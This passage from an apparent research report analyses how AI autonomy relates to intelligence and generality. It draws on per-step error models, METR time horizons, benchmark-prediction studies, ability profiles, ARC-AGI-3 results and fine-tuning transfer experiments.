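| 99% | 69 | 22 | 693 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 6,931 |

Improvements in per-step accuracy lengthen the tasks a system can complete most when accuracy is already high. Going from 90% to 97% adds 16 steps to the length of task it can finish without error half the time, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 624. An exam could easily miss the second improvement. On 100 questions, a 99% system would get a perfect score 37% of the time and a 99.9% system 90% of the time.

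A system with 90% accuracy per step would do well on most exams but have only about even odds of finishing a seven-step task. This may be why Aguirre wrote in early 2025 that autonomy lagged in AI systems. The lag could therefore arise even if autonomy were nothing more than accuracy.

Real systems can also notice and repair mistakes. The last column assumes that only a tenth of the system's errors are fatal and that repairs take no extra steps. A 97% system with this skill can manage 231 steps, more than three times as many as a 99% system without it. Two models with the same accuracy per step could differ tenfold in how long they can work alone. Repairing errors also takes intelligence, but exams that ask for one answer per question barely test it.

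Early errors can also cause later ones. Suppose a system can finish a 100-step task after one mistake but not after two. With a constant error rate of 1% per step, it finishes 74% of the time. If the first mistake raises the error rate to 5% for the rest of the task, it finishes 46% of the time, although its accuracy on a test of single steps would still be 99%.

### Experiments on long execution

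Sinha and colleagues tested the chain model on a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn, each language model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect in the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed above 50% for considerably longer than smaller ones, although their first-turn scores left almost no room for improvement.

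Accuracy fell as the task went on, so the error rate was not constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, stayed almost perfect when the record had no errors, but did worse as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this decline, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Greater size and prior reasoning both let models complete longer tasks, but only reasoning stopped earlier errors from causing new ones.

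Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers leading models could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The counts were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the chain model, these lengths imply error rates of between 0.01% and 0.19% per step. All four models would therefore score above 99.8% on an exam of single additions, even though GPT-5's longest task was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

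The task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed runs on three agent tests to see whether the same thing happens in more realistic work. They judged that earlier mistakes had led to later ones in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They acknowledge that it is hard to judge objectively whether a step in such tasks is correct.

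### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures the length of tasks in human time instead of steps. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

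chance of success = σ(β(log H − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, β is the steepness of the curve, and H is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. Both figures measure human working time, not the agent's, which is typically several times shorter on tasks the agent completes.

This formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of the model's capability and the logarithm of human time in place of the test's difficulty. METR describes the horizon as a measure of how difficult a task the model can do. So although researchers use horizons to measure autonomy, a horizon is also a capability score for a particular set of tasks, and we should expect it to correlate with other capability scores.

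METR requires each task to be a coherent piece of work that people couldn't trivially split up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. By that rule, adding up 2,000 numbers isn't a long task either. METR has in mind tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

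The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026 (*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, 2026). Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attribute the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable, adapting better to mistakes, and improving at logical reasoning and tool use. These causes include both ordinary intelligence and the ability to recover from errors.

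Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of those. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

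Horizons have risen along with general capability scores. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Epoch's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so each doubling of the horizon has come with roughly four points on the index. Much of this agreement could come from both measures rising over time, so it would be more informative to compare horizons and index scores among models released within a few months of each other.

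### Differences between kinds of work

Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating computers. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If two areas differed by a factor of 100, a model with a 12-hour horizon in one would have about a seven-minute horizon in the other.

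A model's horizon seems to depend heavily on how good the model is at the work in question, which ties the horizon to both intelligence and generality. If the capacity for unaided work were a general trait, separate from skill at the task, a model's horizons in different areas would be much closer together than they are.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because software can check the results. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement from the November update. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 also made poor choices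 about which measures of success to focus on.

These weaknesses may just mean that models are less intelligent in areas where developers can't easily check answers during training, so they don't show that judgement and autonomy are separate. But a horizon measured on checkable software tasks probably overstates how long a model could work alone on less well-defined tasks.

### Consistency across repeated runs

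An agent with a 50% success rate might have even odds on every task, or it might always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest. GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, was somewhere in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If GPT-5 made fatal errors at a constant rate per minute of human time, as the chain model assumes, it would succeed in all six runs on fewer than one in 15 of these tasks and fail in all six on fewer than one in 20. The actual results were quite different, so most of its failures were probably not random slips. GPT-5 kept failing the same tasks, presumably because they required knowledge or skill it didn't have. This supports the view that horizons measure intelligence more than endurance.

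Its 80% horizon fits this explanation. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR's figure was only 25 minutes. When tasks of every length include some that are manageable and some that are impossible, success declines more gradually with length than the chain model predicts, so the gap between the two horizons is wider.

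Many users would want a much higher success rate than 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The chain model would give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while a curve of METR's type through the two reported horizons would give about half a minute. Neither figure is a measurement, but they suggest that a 50% horizon of more than two hours guarantees little about dependable work.

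Better agents are bound to look more consistent in some respects. If an agent has the same chance of success on every run, two runs of a task will have the same outcome 50% of the time when that chance is 50%, and 82% when it is 90%. Researchers therefore have to compare agents with similar average success to find out whether consistency is a separate property. On the tasks above, two runs by GPT-5 would have the same outcome about 83% of the time, assuming it solves the third of tasks with mixed results half the time. Another agent could have the same average success but produce matching outcomes much less often.

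METR reports very similar trends for 50% and 80% horizons, so average performance and dependability have improved together over several years. They may not improve equally from one model to the next. According to tdo, between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 the 50% horizon rose by about half, from 92 to 137 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose by a quarter, from 20 to 25 minutes. The estimates are so imprecise that this difference could be noise.

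### Predicting agent tests from other tests

Other researchers have tried to predict scores on agent tests directly from ordinary ones. An early study, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), analysed 77 models' scores on ordinary tests. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%.

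They then used three such components to predict how chat models would do on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the weaker models and held out the top 10%. The curve predicted the held-out scores accurately, even though these were well above the scores used to fit it. But only three scores were held out, two for GPT-4 and one for Claude 2. The prediction also depended heavily on HumanEval, the short programming test, so a model's particular strengths mattered as well as its overall level.

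*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) made predictions for 38 models, always fitting on older models and checking on newer ones. These are the typical errors (root mean square) for four predictors.

| Predictor | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| First principal component of the other tests | 6.8 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 8.0 |
| Computing power used in training | 10.2 |
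| Release date | 14.6 |

Test scores predicted performance much better than release date did, so the tests share more than a common upward trend. However, the six predicted tests were ordinary ones, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, so the prediction errors don't show how well the method works for agents.

Pimpale and colleagues then ran 17 models as agents and used Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast scores on agent tests. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, they forecast 54% with simple agent software and 87% with the best available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple setup, while the best public system using it solved 62%. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the software and no exam score could predict it.

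### Using cheap questions as a substitute for agent tests

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *PACE*. To estimate agent scores without paying for agent tests, they collected 19 non-agent tests with almost 60,000 questions in total. For each agent test, their method picks 100 of these questions, mostly by how closely models' results on a question correlate with their agent scores. It then fits a formula that predicts the agent score from the answers. They did this 14 times, each time leaving out a different one of 14 models and predicting its score.

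All the models were from 2025 or 2026 and used the same agent software, so neither years of general progress nor software differences could explain much of the result.

| Agent test | What the model does | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | answers research questions with tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs software | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
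| SWE-bench Multimodal | repairs software, with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | writes tests that expose bugs | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

The smallest error occurred alongside the worst ranking. The models' scores on SWE-bench Verified were probably close together, in which case even a poor formula would miss by only a few points. Lasso, a standard statistical method that Song and colleagues used for comparison, had an error of 2.8 points on this test, but its ranking was almost useless (a correlation of 0.15). The rankings are therefore better evidence than the errors, and PACE put about one pair of models in five in the wrong order.

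The choice of questions is also odd, since 63 of the 100 used for SWE-bench Verified came from tests of visual puzzles and web pages, although the repairs involve only text. Song and colleagues suggest that these questions best distinguish the leading models, while most of the models can already answer basic programming questions. This would make sense if a general factor affects both kinds of task. But some questions may also predict repair scores because they distinguish one company's models from another's. If one company's models are good at both visual puzzles and software repair, puzzle scores will predict repair scores even if the two tasks require different abilities. With only 14 models, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

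Song and colleagues expect larger errors for models with a new architecture or a different kind of training. A regulator would most want to know about the models that break the pattern, and an average error over 14 fairly similar models gives little idea of how wrong the formula could be about one of them.

### What a successful prediction can establish

The PACE results show that ordinary tests and agent tests share a good deal of variance, even among recent models. For GAIA, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.78, so the predictions accounted for about 61% of the variance. But even with the best linear adjustment, the remaining errors would be about 63% as widely spread as the scores. For SWE-bench Verified, where the correlation was 0.61, the figure would be 79%. Zhu's linear predictions did better, but on a sample with a wider range of ability.

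Some of the unexplained variance is noise, since agent tests have a limited number of tasks and results vary between runs. The rest could come from abilities that matter more in long tasks, such as correcting errors. A prediction error doesn't show which is responsible, so researchers would have to check whether a model that beats its prediction on one agent test also does so on others.

Even a perfect prediction would show only that the two properties were correlated in the models tested so far, not that they are the same property. Song and colleagues warn that a developer who knew the 100 questions could train a model to answer them without making it a better agent. The formula would then wrongly predict a higher agent score.

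These studies also leave out the other two kinds of autonomy, initiative and the independence people grant. Pimpale and colleagues gave every model full control of a virtual computer and told it never to ask the user for help. All the models therefore had the same permissions and little choice about whether to carry on alone. Differences in either kind of autonomy could hardly have appeared in the scores, so the scores can't show whether intelligence predicts them.

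## How uneven single models are across abilities

Accurate predictions of agent scores from exam scores show how models rank against each other, but they don't show how even any one model's abilities are. If two tests correlated perfectly, each model could still be much better at one than the other.

Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on a coding test. The table gives three possible sets of scores for them on a test of picture puzzles.

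| Model | Coding | Puzzles, steady gap | Puzzles, shrinking gap | Puzzles, growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 40 | 12 |
| C | 90 | 30 | 70 | 14 |

In all three cases the puzzle scores correlate perfectly with the coding scores, and one component explains all the variance. The usual rescaling turns each of these columns into the same three numbers (about −1.2, 0 and 1.2). But model C's scores on the two tests are 60 points apart in the first case, 20 in the second and 76 in the third. So the correlation can be perfect whether better models are more even, less even or no different.

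Raw percentages aren't a good guide to unevenness either. A model may score 90% on one test and 30% on another only because the second is harder. To compare abilities within one model, researchers need a common scale. They can rate how much each question demands of each ability, or compare the model with people.

### Rating questions by what they demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates questions on 18 scales from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a fully competent person would need to answer it. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding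 other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, using a written description of each level with three examples. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a joint rating for each. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each ability, they plotted the share of questions a model got right at each level of demand. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used the same kind of characteristic curve to calculate capability and generality, but not a separate one for each ability. To stop other demands from interfering, Zhou and colleagues counted a question at a given level only if none of its other demands was higher. A model's ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model,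 has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. A model's 18 abilities make up its profile.

Unlike a factor score, a profile doesn't depend on which other models are in the study. It also depends much less on how hard the test is. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the natural-science questions right. If Zhou and colleagues had repeated the hardest ones 500 times, its average would have dropped below 40%, but its ability score would still have been 4.3.

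A profile suggests where a model will fail. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Zhou and colleagues made their actual predictions with a more flexible method, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They fitted one to each model's past results, using the 18 demands and the difficulty of guessing the answer as inputs. The middle column of the table shows the same measure of prediction that Hardy and colleagues used, on which guessing scores 0.5.

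| Questions to predict | Right answers ranked above wrong ones | Average error in predicted success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of the fitting | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the fitting | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text did as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks but reached only 0.79 on new ones. The ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over between tasks. They were least dependable for models that reason at length before answering. The figures for those models fell by 0.05 to 0.11 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to gaps in the data, including a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models.

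Just six of the scales predicted success almost as well as all 18, so good predictions don't prove that there are 18 separate abilities. But the models' profiles differ in shape. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while reasoning models were better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. Some small models trained on the outputs of larger reasoning models had this advantage too, although they knew less. Reasoning models also did better on questions about other minds, but there were only about 300 of those.

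Comparing two abilities within a single profile is riskier than comparing two profiles. It assumes that level 4 is about as demanding on one scale as on another, and agreement between raters doesn't establish this. If the level descriptions for social understanding were too easy to meet, every model would look strong in that ability.

The ratings also suggest that the general factors in earlier sections may come partly from how people build tests, because many benchmarks require several abilities at once. One set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also relies considerably on most of the other abilities. Tests that share an ability will correlate even when the abilities themselves don't. For example, if three abilities were unrelated and equally variable, a test that added up the first and second would correlate at 0.5 with a test that added up the second and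 third.

Of the 18 scales, the one for how long a person would need to answer a question comes closest to measuring the capacity for unaided work. It lets a researcher distinguish long questions, such as ten easy additions marked as one question, from deep ones. But few of the benchmarks require a model to act and respond to results, so the profiles provide little evidence about any kind of autonomy.

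### Comparing models with an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead measures models against people. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten abilities worth ten points each. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses.

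| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The weakest ability was storing long-term memories, which means learning from recent experience and keeping what was learned. Neither model scored any points for it. GPT-5's next weakest ability was speed, followed by working memory, retrieval (which includes not making things up) and vision.

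The total is a poor measure of generality because strengths can make up for weaknesses. A model with full marks for nine abilities and zero for storing memories would get 90%, the same as a model with nine points out of ten for every ability. Yet the first would be unable to learn a colleague's preferences or remember yesterday's work, while the second would have no serious gap. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, penalizes weaknesses too heavily. A single zero makes the whole result zero, as it would for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.

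*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that this kind of breadth means covering the ten areas, not coping with unfamiliar conditions. The definition excludes acting autonomously and doesn't specify whether a model may rely on a person to prompt it for each answer. Planning counts, but only as one part of on-the-spot reasoning. A system could therefore score 100% even if its owner approved every action.

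### Whether human categories fit machines

Psychologists arrived at these ten abilities by studying which scores rise and fall together in people. The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found suggest that the same scores needn't move together in machines. Zhou and colleagues argue that some human categories, such as reasoning and comprehension, are meaningful for machines, but that working memory and processing speed are "not very insightful for AI systems". A model's speed, for instance, depends partly on the hardware it runs on.

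Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that this theory of human abilities has the most evidence behind it. They also want to test the abilities directly, because a model can sometimes pass an ordinary benchmark by using a strength to compensate for a weakness. Using human categories is reasonable because they define their target as human versatility. A model that can't remember anything new lacks something people have, whether or not memory is a natural category for machines.

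But this reply justifies the categories only as a checklist. It doesn't show that a model's working memory score, for example, would predict how well the model does on other tasks that seem to need working memory. Zhou and colleagues chose categories that also draw on research into animals and AI, then tested whether those categories could predict success on new tasks, which is a better way to judge them.

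The two disputed categories, working memory and speed, don't explain much of the unevenness. Without them, GPT-4 would score 27.5% instead of 27%, and GPT-5 would score 62.5% instead of 57%. GPT-5 would still get full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories.

### Unfamiliar games

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but it did badly at simple puzzle games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

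ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in unfamiliar interactive games. The model sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules, the goal or what the squares represent, so it has to experiment. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A model gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished.

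When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports later scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

| Model | Standard software | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
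| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. With the standard software, which is the same for every company, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other software also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI found that these two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With them, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

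GPT-5.6 Sol's low score was therefore partly due to the test conditions. But better software can't fully explain later progress, because scores with the standard software also rose about tenfold between July and December.

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the remaining weakness is more about memory than solving puzzles. With the standard software, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned. With its own memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning turned off. At the highest setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This fits the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which storing new information was the weakest ability. The results also show that a product can make up for a weakness in the model it is built around.

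Doing well at these games is evidence of generality, though not across all kinds of work, because a model can't rely on having seen the rules before. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations, and doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks and to do best where software can verify the answer.

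### Uneven success at one company's research

An AI system's ability to work unaided can vary greatly even within one profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how the company's researchers use AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

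If both kinds of task were equally long, the chain model from the previous section would imply that agents made fatal errors nearly six times as often when writing inference code as when doing the other kind. METR found that time horizons differ between fields, but both tasks are part of building AI systems, and the same company's agents did both.

These figures come from real work, so they depend on which tasks researchers chose to give agents. If the monitoring tasks were all routine but the coding tasks included the researchers' hardest problems, the difference in success would exaggerate the difference in ability. The result also doesn't fully match Marcus's expectation. Agents failed at inference code three times out of four, even though engineers can usually test whether it works and how fast it runs, so a task can evidently be easy to check and still be hard for an agent.

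### Whether profiles are flattening

Models have improved at most things without necessarily becoming more even. In the scores by Hendrycks and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst ability grew from eight points for GPT-4 to ten for GPT-5. The standard deviation across the ten abilities rose from 2.7 to 3.1, but relative to the average score it fell from 0.99 to 0.55.

The right measure depends on what it will be used for. For work that requires every ability, the lowest score matters most, and it was zero for both models. Three of the ten abilities (memory storage, memory retrieval and speed) didn't improve, while mathematics, reasoning and hearing accounted for 19 of the 30 points gained.

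A scale with a maximum will also eventually make profiles look flatter. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so a later model that proves open conjectures can't score higher. Any further rise in the total has to come from weaker abilities. A model that reached 100% would look perfectly even, although it might be far beyond human level in mathematics and barely at human level in everything else. The scales that Zhou and colleagues use have no upper limit, which avoids this problem as long as researchers keep adding harder questions.

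A large gap can close quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score with the standard software rose from below 1% to 81.2% within nine months. But developers were likely to work on this kind of ability once a prominent test had exposed the weakness, so the gain doesn't show that untested abilities improved as much.

People who design tests also look for what models still can't do. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize organisers plan to launch a fourth benchmark in early 2027, made up of tasks that require inventing new ideas. If the best models do badly on it, they will look very uneven again, even if they have improved at everything since the previous test. To find out whether models' abilities are becoming more even, researchers would have to give successive models the same broad set of tests, including some that developers haven't targeted, and score them on scales without a ceiling.

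OpenAI's research figures also don't yet show whether the gap between monitoring and inference coding has grown, shrunk or stayed the same. The agents' overall success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, but that could have happened in any of the three cases.

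## What happens when developers change one property on purpose

To find out whether one property can change without the others, someone has to change it and check whether the others change too. Correlations between scores can't replace this test.

Suppose a model's two abilities are each the sum of a shared time trend and some independent variation. Across models, the trend has a variance of 4 and each ability's independent variation has a variance of 1. Each ability has a variance of 5 and shares 4 of it with the other, so the two correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. But models released at the same time are at the same point on the trend, so the correlation among them is zero. A developer could raise the independent part of one ability by any amount without changing the other ability.

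Adjusting for release date would expose this trend, but other shared influences also make abilities correlate. Krakauer points out that developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and aim for benchmarks they already know. They also copy each other's methods, and a company with a large budget can afford to improve everything. If the shared factor in the example is budget instead of time, the abilities correlate at 0.8 even among models released in the same week.

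A weak correlation wouldn't prove that abilities are separate either. Training for one ability might also improve another, but if the companies that invest most in the first invest less in the second, the two effects could cancel out and leave no correlation.

### One underlying ability or many

Epoch AI describes two explanations for why models' scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unconnected and must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

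The history of AI has examples of each. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent explanation, partly because developers now spend heavily on practice environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to do this if general training improved everything, although practice in one industry might also help in others.

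Krakauer summarises a similar argument that psychologists have had about people for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability causes people's scores on different tests to correlate. If he was right, training that raises this ability should raise scores on every test, especially those that depend on it most. Training that only teaches techniques specific to one test should not change scores on the others.

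Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests can correlate without any such ability. Each test might use a large sample of small, unrelated mental elements, and the samples overlap. If there are 1,000 elements and two tests each use a random 800, they will share about 640. The tests then correlate at 640/800, or 0.8, as strongly as in the shared-trend example. Training that improved every element one test uses would raise scores on the other by about 80% as much. But training that improved only a few elements could raise scores on the other test just as much or not at all, depending on whether that test uses those elements.

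According to mutualism, a more recent theory, abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well picks up more vocabulary, which makes reading easier. If this is right, training one ability should do little for the others straight away but make them easier to improve later.

Training a language model on one ability often makes its others worse, which none of these theories predicts. This happens because a model stores everything it has learned in the same set of parameters, so new training can overwrite old skills.

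### Training on mathematics or code alone

Developers have two main ways to train a model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each of the two methods, using only mathematics problems. The model's scores before and after training are below.

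| Tests | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Tests needing little reasoning (average of four) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

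The two methods raised mathematics scores by similar amounts. Reinforcement learning also raised every other score in the table, while imitation lowered the programming and medicine scores and cut the average for tests that need little reasoning by more than half. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast when they examined over 20 publicly available models.

The enormous gain on ACPBench probably has little to do with planning. A second imitation-trained version, which learned from shorter solutions and gained only about five points in mathematics, also jumped to 69.3. The starting model had never learned to follow instructions, so it may simply have failed to answer in the required form. (The published average for the four reasoning tests after reinforcement learning, 60.0, is a misprint. The scores average 51.0, and much of that gain comes from ACPBench.)

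Some of the losses may also be due to the format of the answers. The imitation-trained model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up statements, down from 35.7% for the starting model. Training on mathematics solutions seems unlikely to have erased nearly all of that ability. The model may have kept it but stopped giving answers that the scoring software could recognise.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, got less encouraging results from reinforcement learning. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers, and trained separate copies on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming or knowledge-heavy subjects. Mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 3.1 percentage points and lowered the average on everything else by 1.8. It improved programming scores, but both mathematics and programming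 training lowered scores on tests of law, finance and medicine. When they repeated the mathematics training on a different, 3-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores rose by 6.5 points and the average on everything else rose by 1.4.

The two studies started with different kinds of model, which may explain much of the difference between their results. Any practice at answering questions improves a raw model's scores everywhere, while a model that already answers well can gain only from what the new problems specifically teach. Hu and colleagues also found that the gap between trained and untrained subjects widened as training continued, which would make sense if models learn the generally useful skills early.

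Hu and colleagues' knowledge-trained copy is harder to explain, because it got significantly better at mathematics but worse at the knowledge-heavy tests. They suggest that open-ended reasoning includes the skills needed for structured problems. But training can hardly have improved mathematics by strengthening open-ended reasoning if that reasoning got weaker. It might instead have improved some general habit, such as checking steps, that matters more in mathematics than in law.

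*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) also found that effects depend on the starting model. Training on code improved an instruction-tuned model on most other tests. The base version of that model picked up the rigid format of the code data, so the scoring software couldn't find its answers to other questions. Mathematics training helped with puzzles but often reduced programming scores, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for programming. These mixed results give no reason to expect a fixed rate of transfer between two subjects.

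### Training on agent tasks

For the question of autonomy, it matters more whether developers can change how well a model works unaided without changing what it knows or how well it reasons. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model, small enough for a phone, on three sets of training data: long reasoning problems, records of agents working through tasks over many turns, and a mixture of both.

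| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 90.8 | 38.3 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Agent tasks only | 30.0 | 2.6 | 12.0 | 25.4 |
| Both | 91.2 | 37.1 | 29.3 | 27.0 |

Adding agent data to the reasoning data raised the software repair score from 0% to 27%, while scores on the two mathematics tests and the programming test changed by about two points at most. Adding reasoning data to the agent data raised the MATH-500 score by 61 points and the software repair score by less than two. If a single underlying ability were responsible for both kinds of score, one could not have risen so much while the other barely changed.

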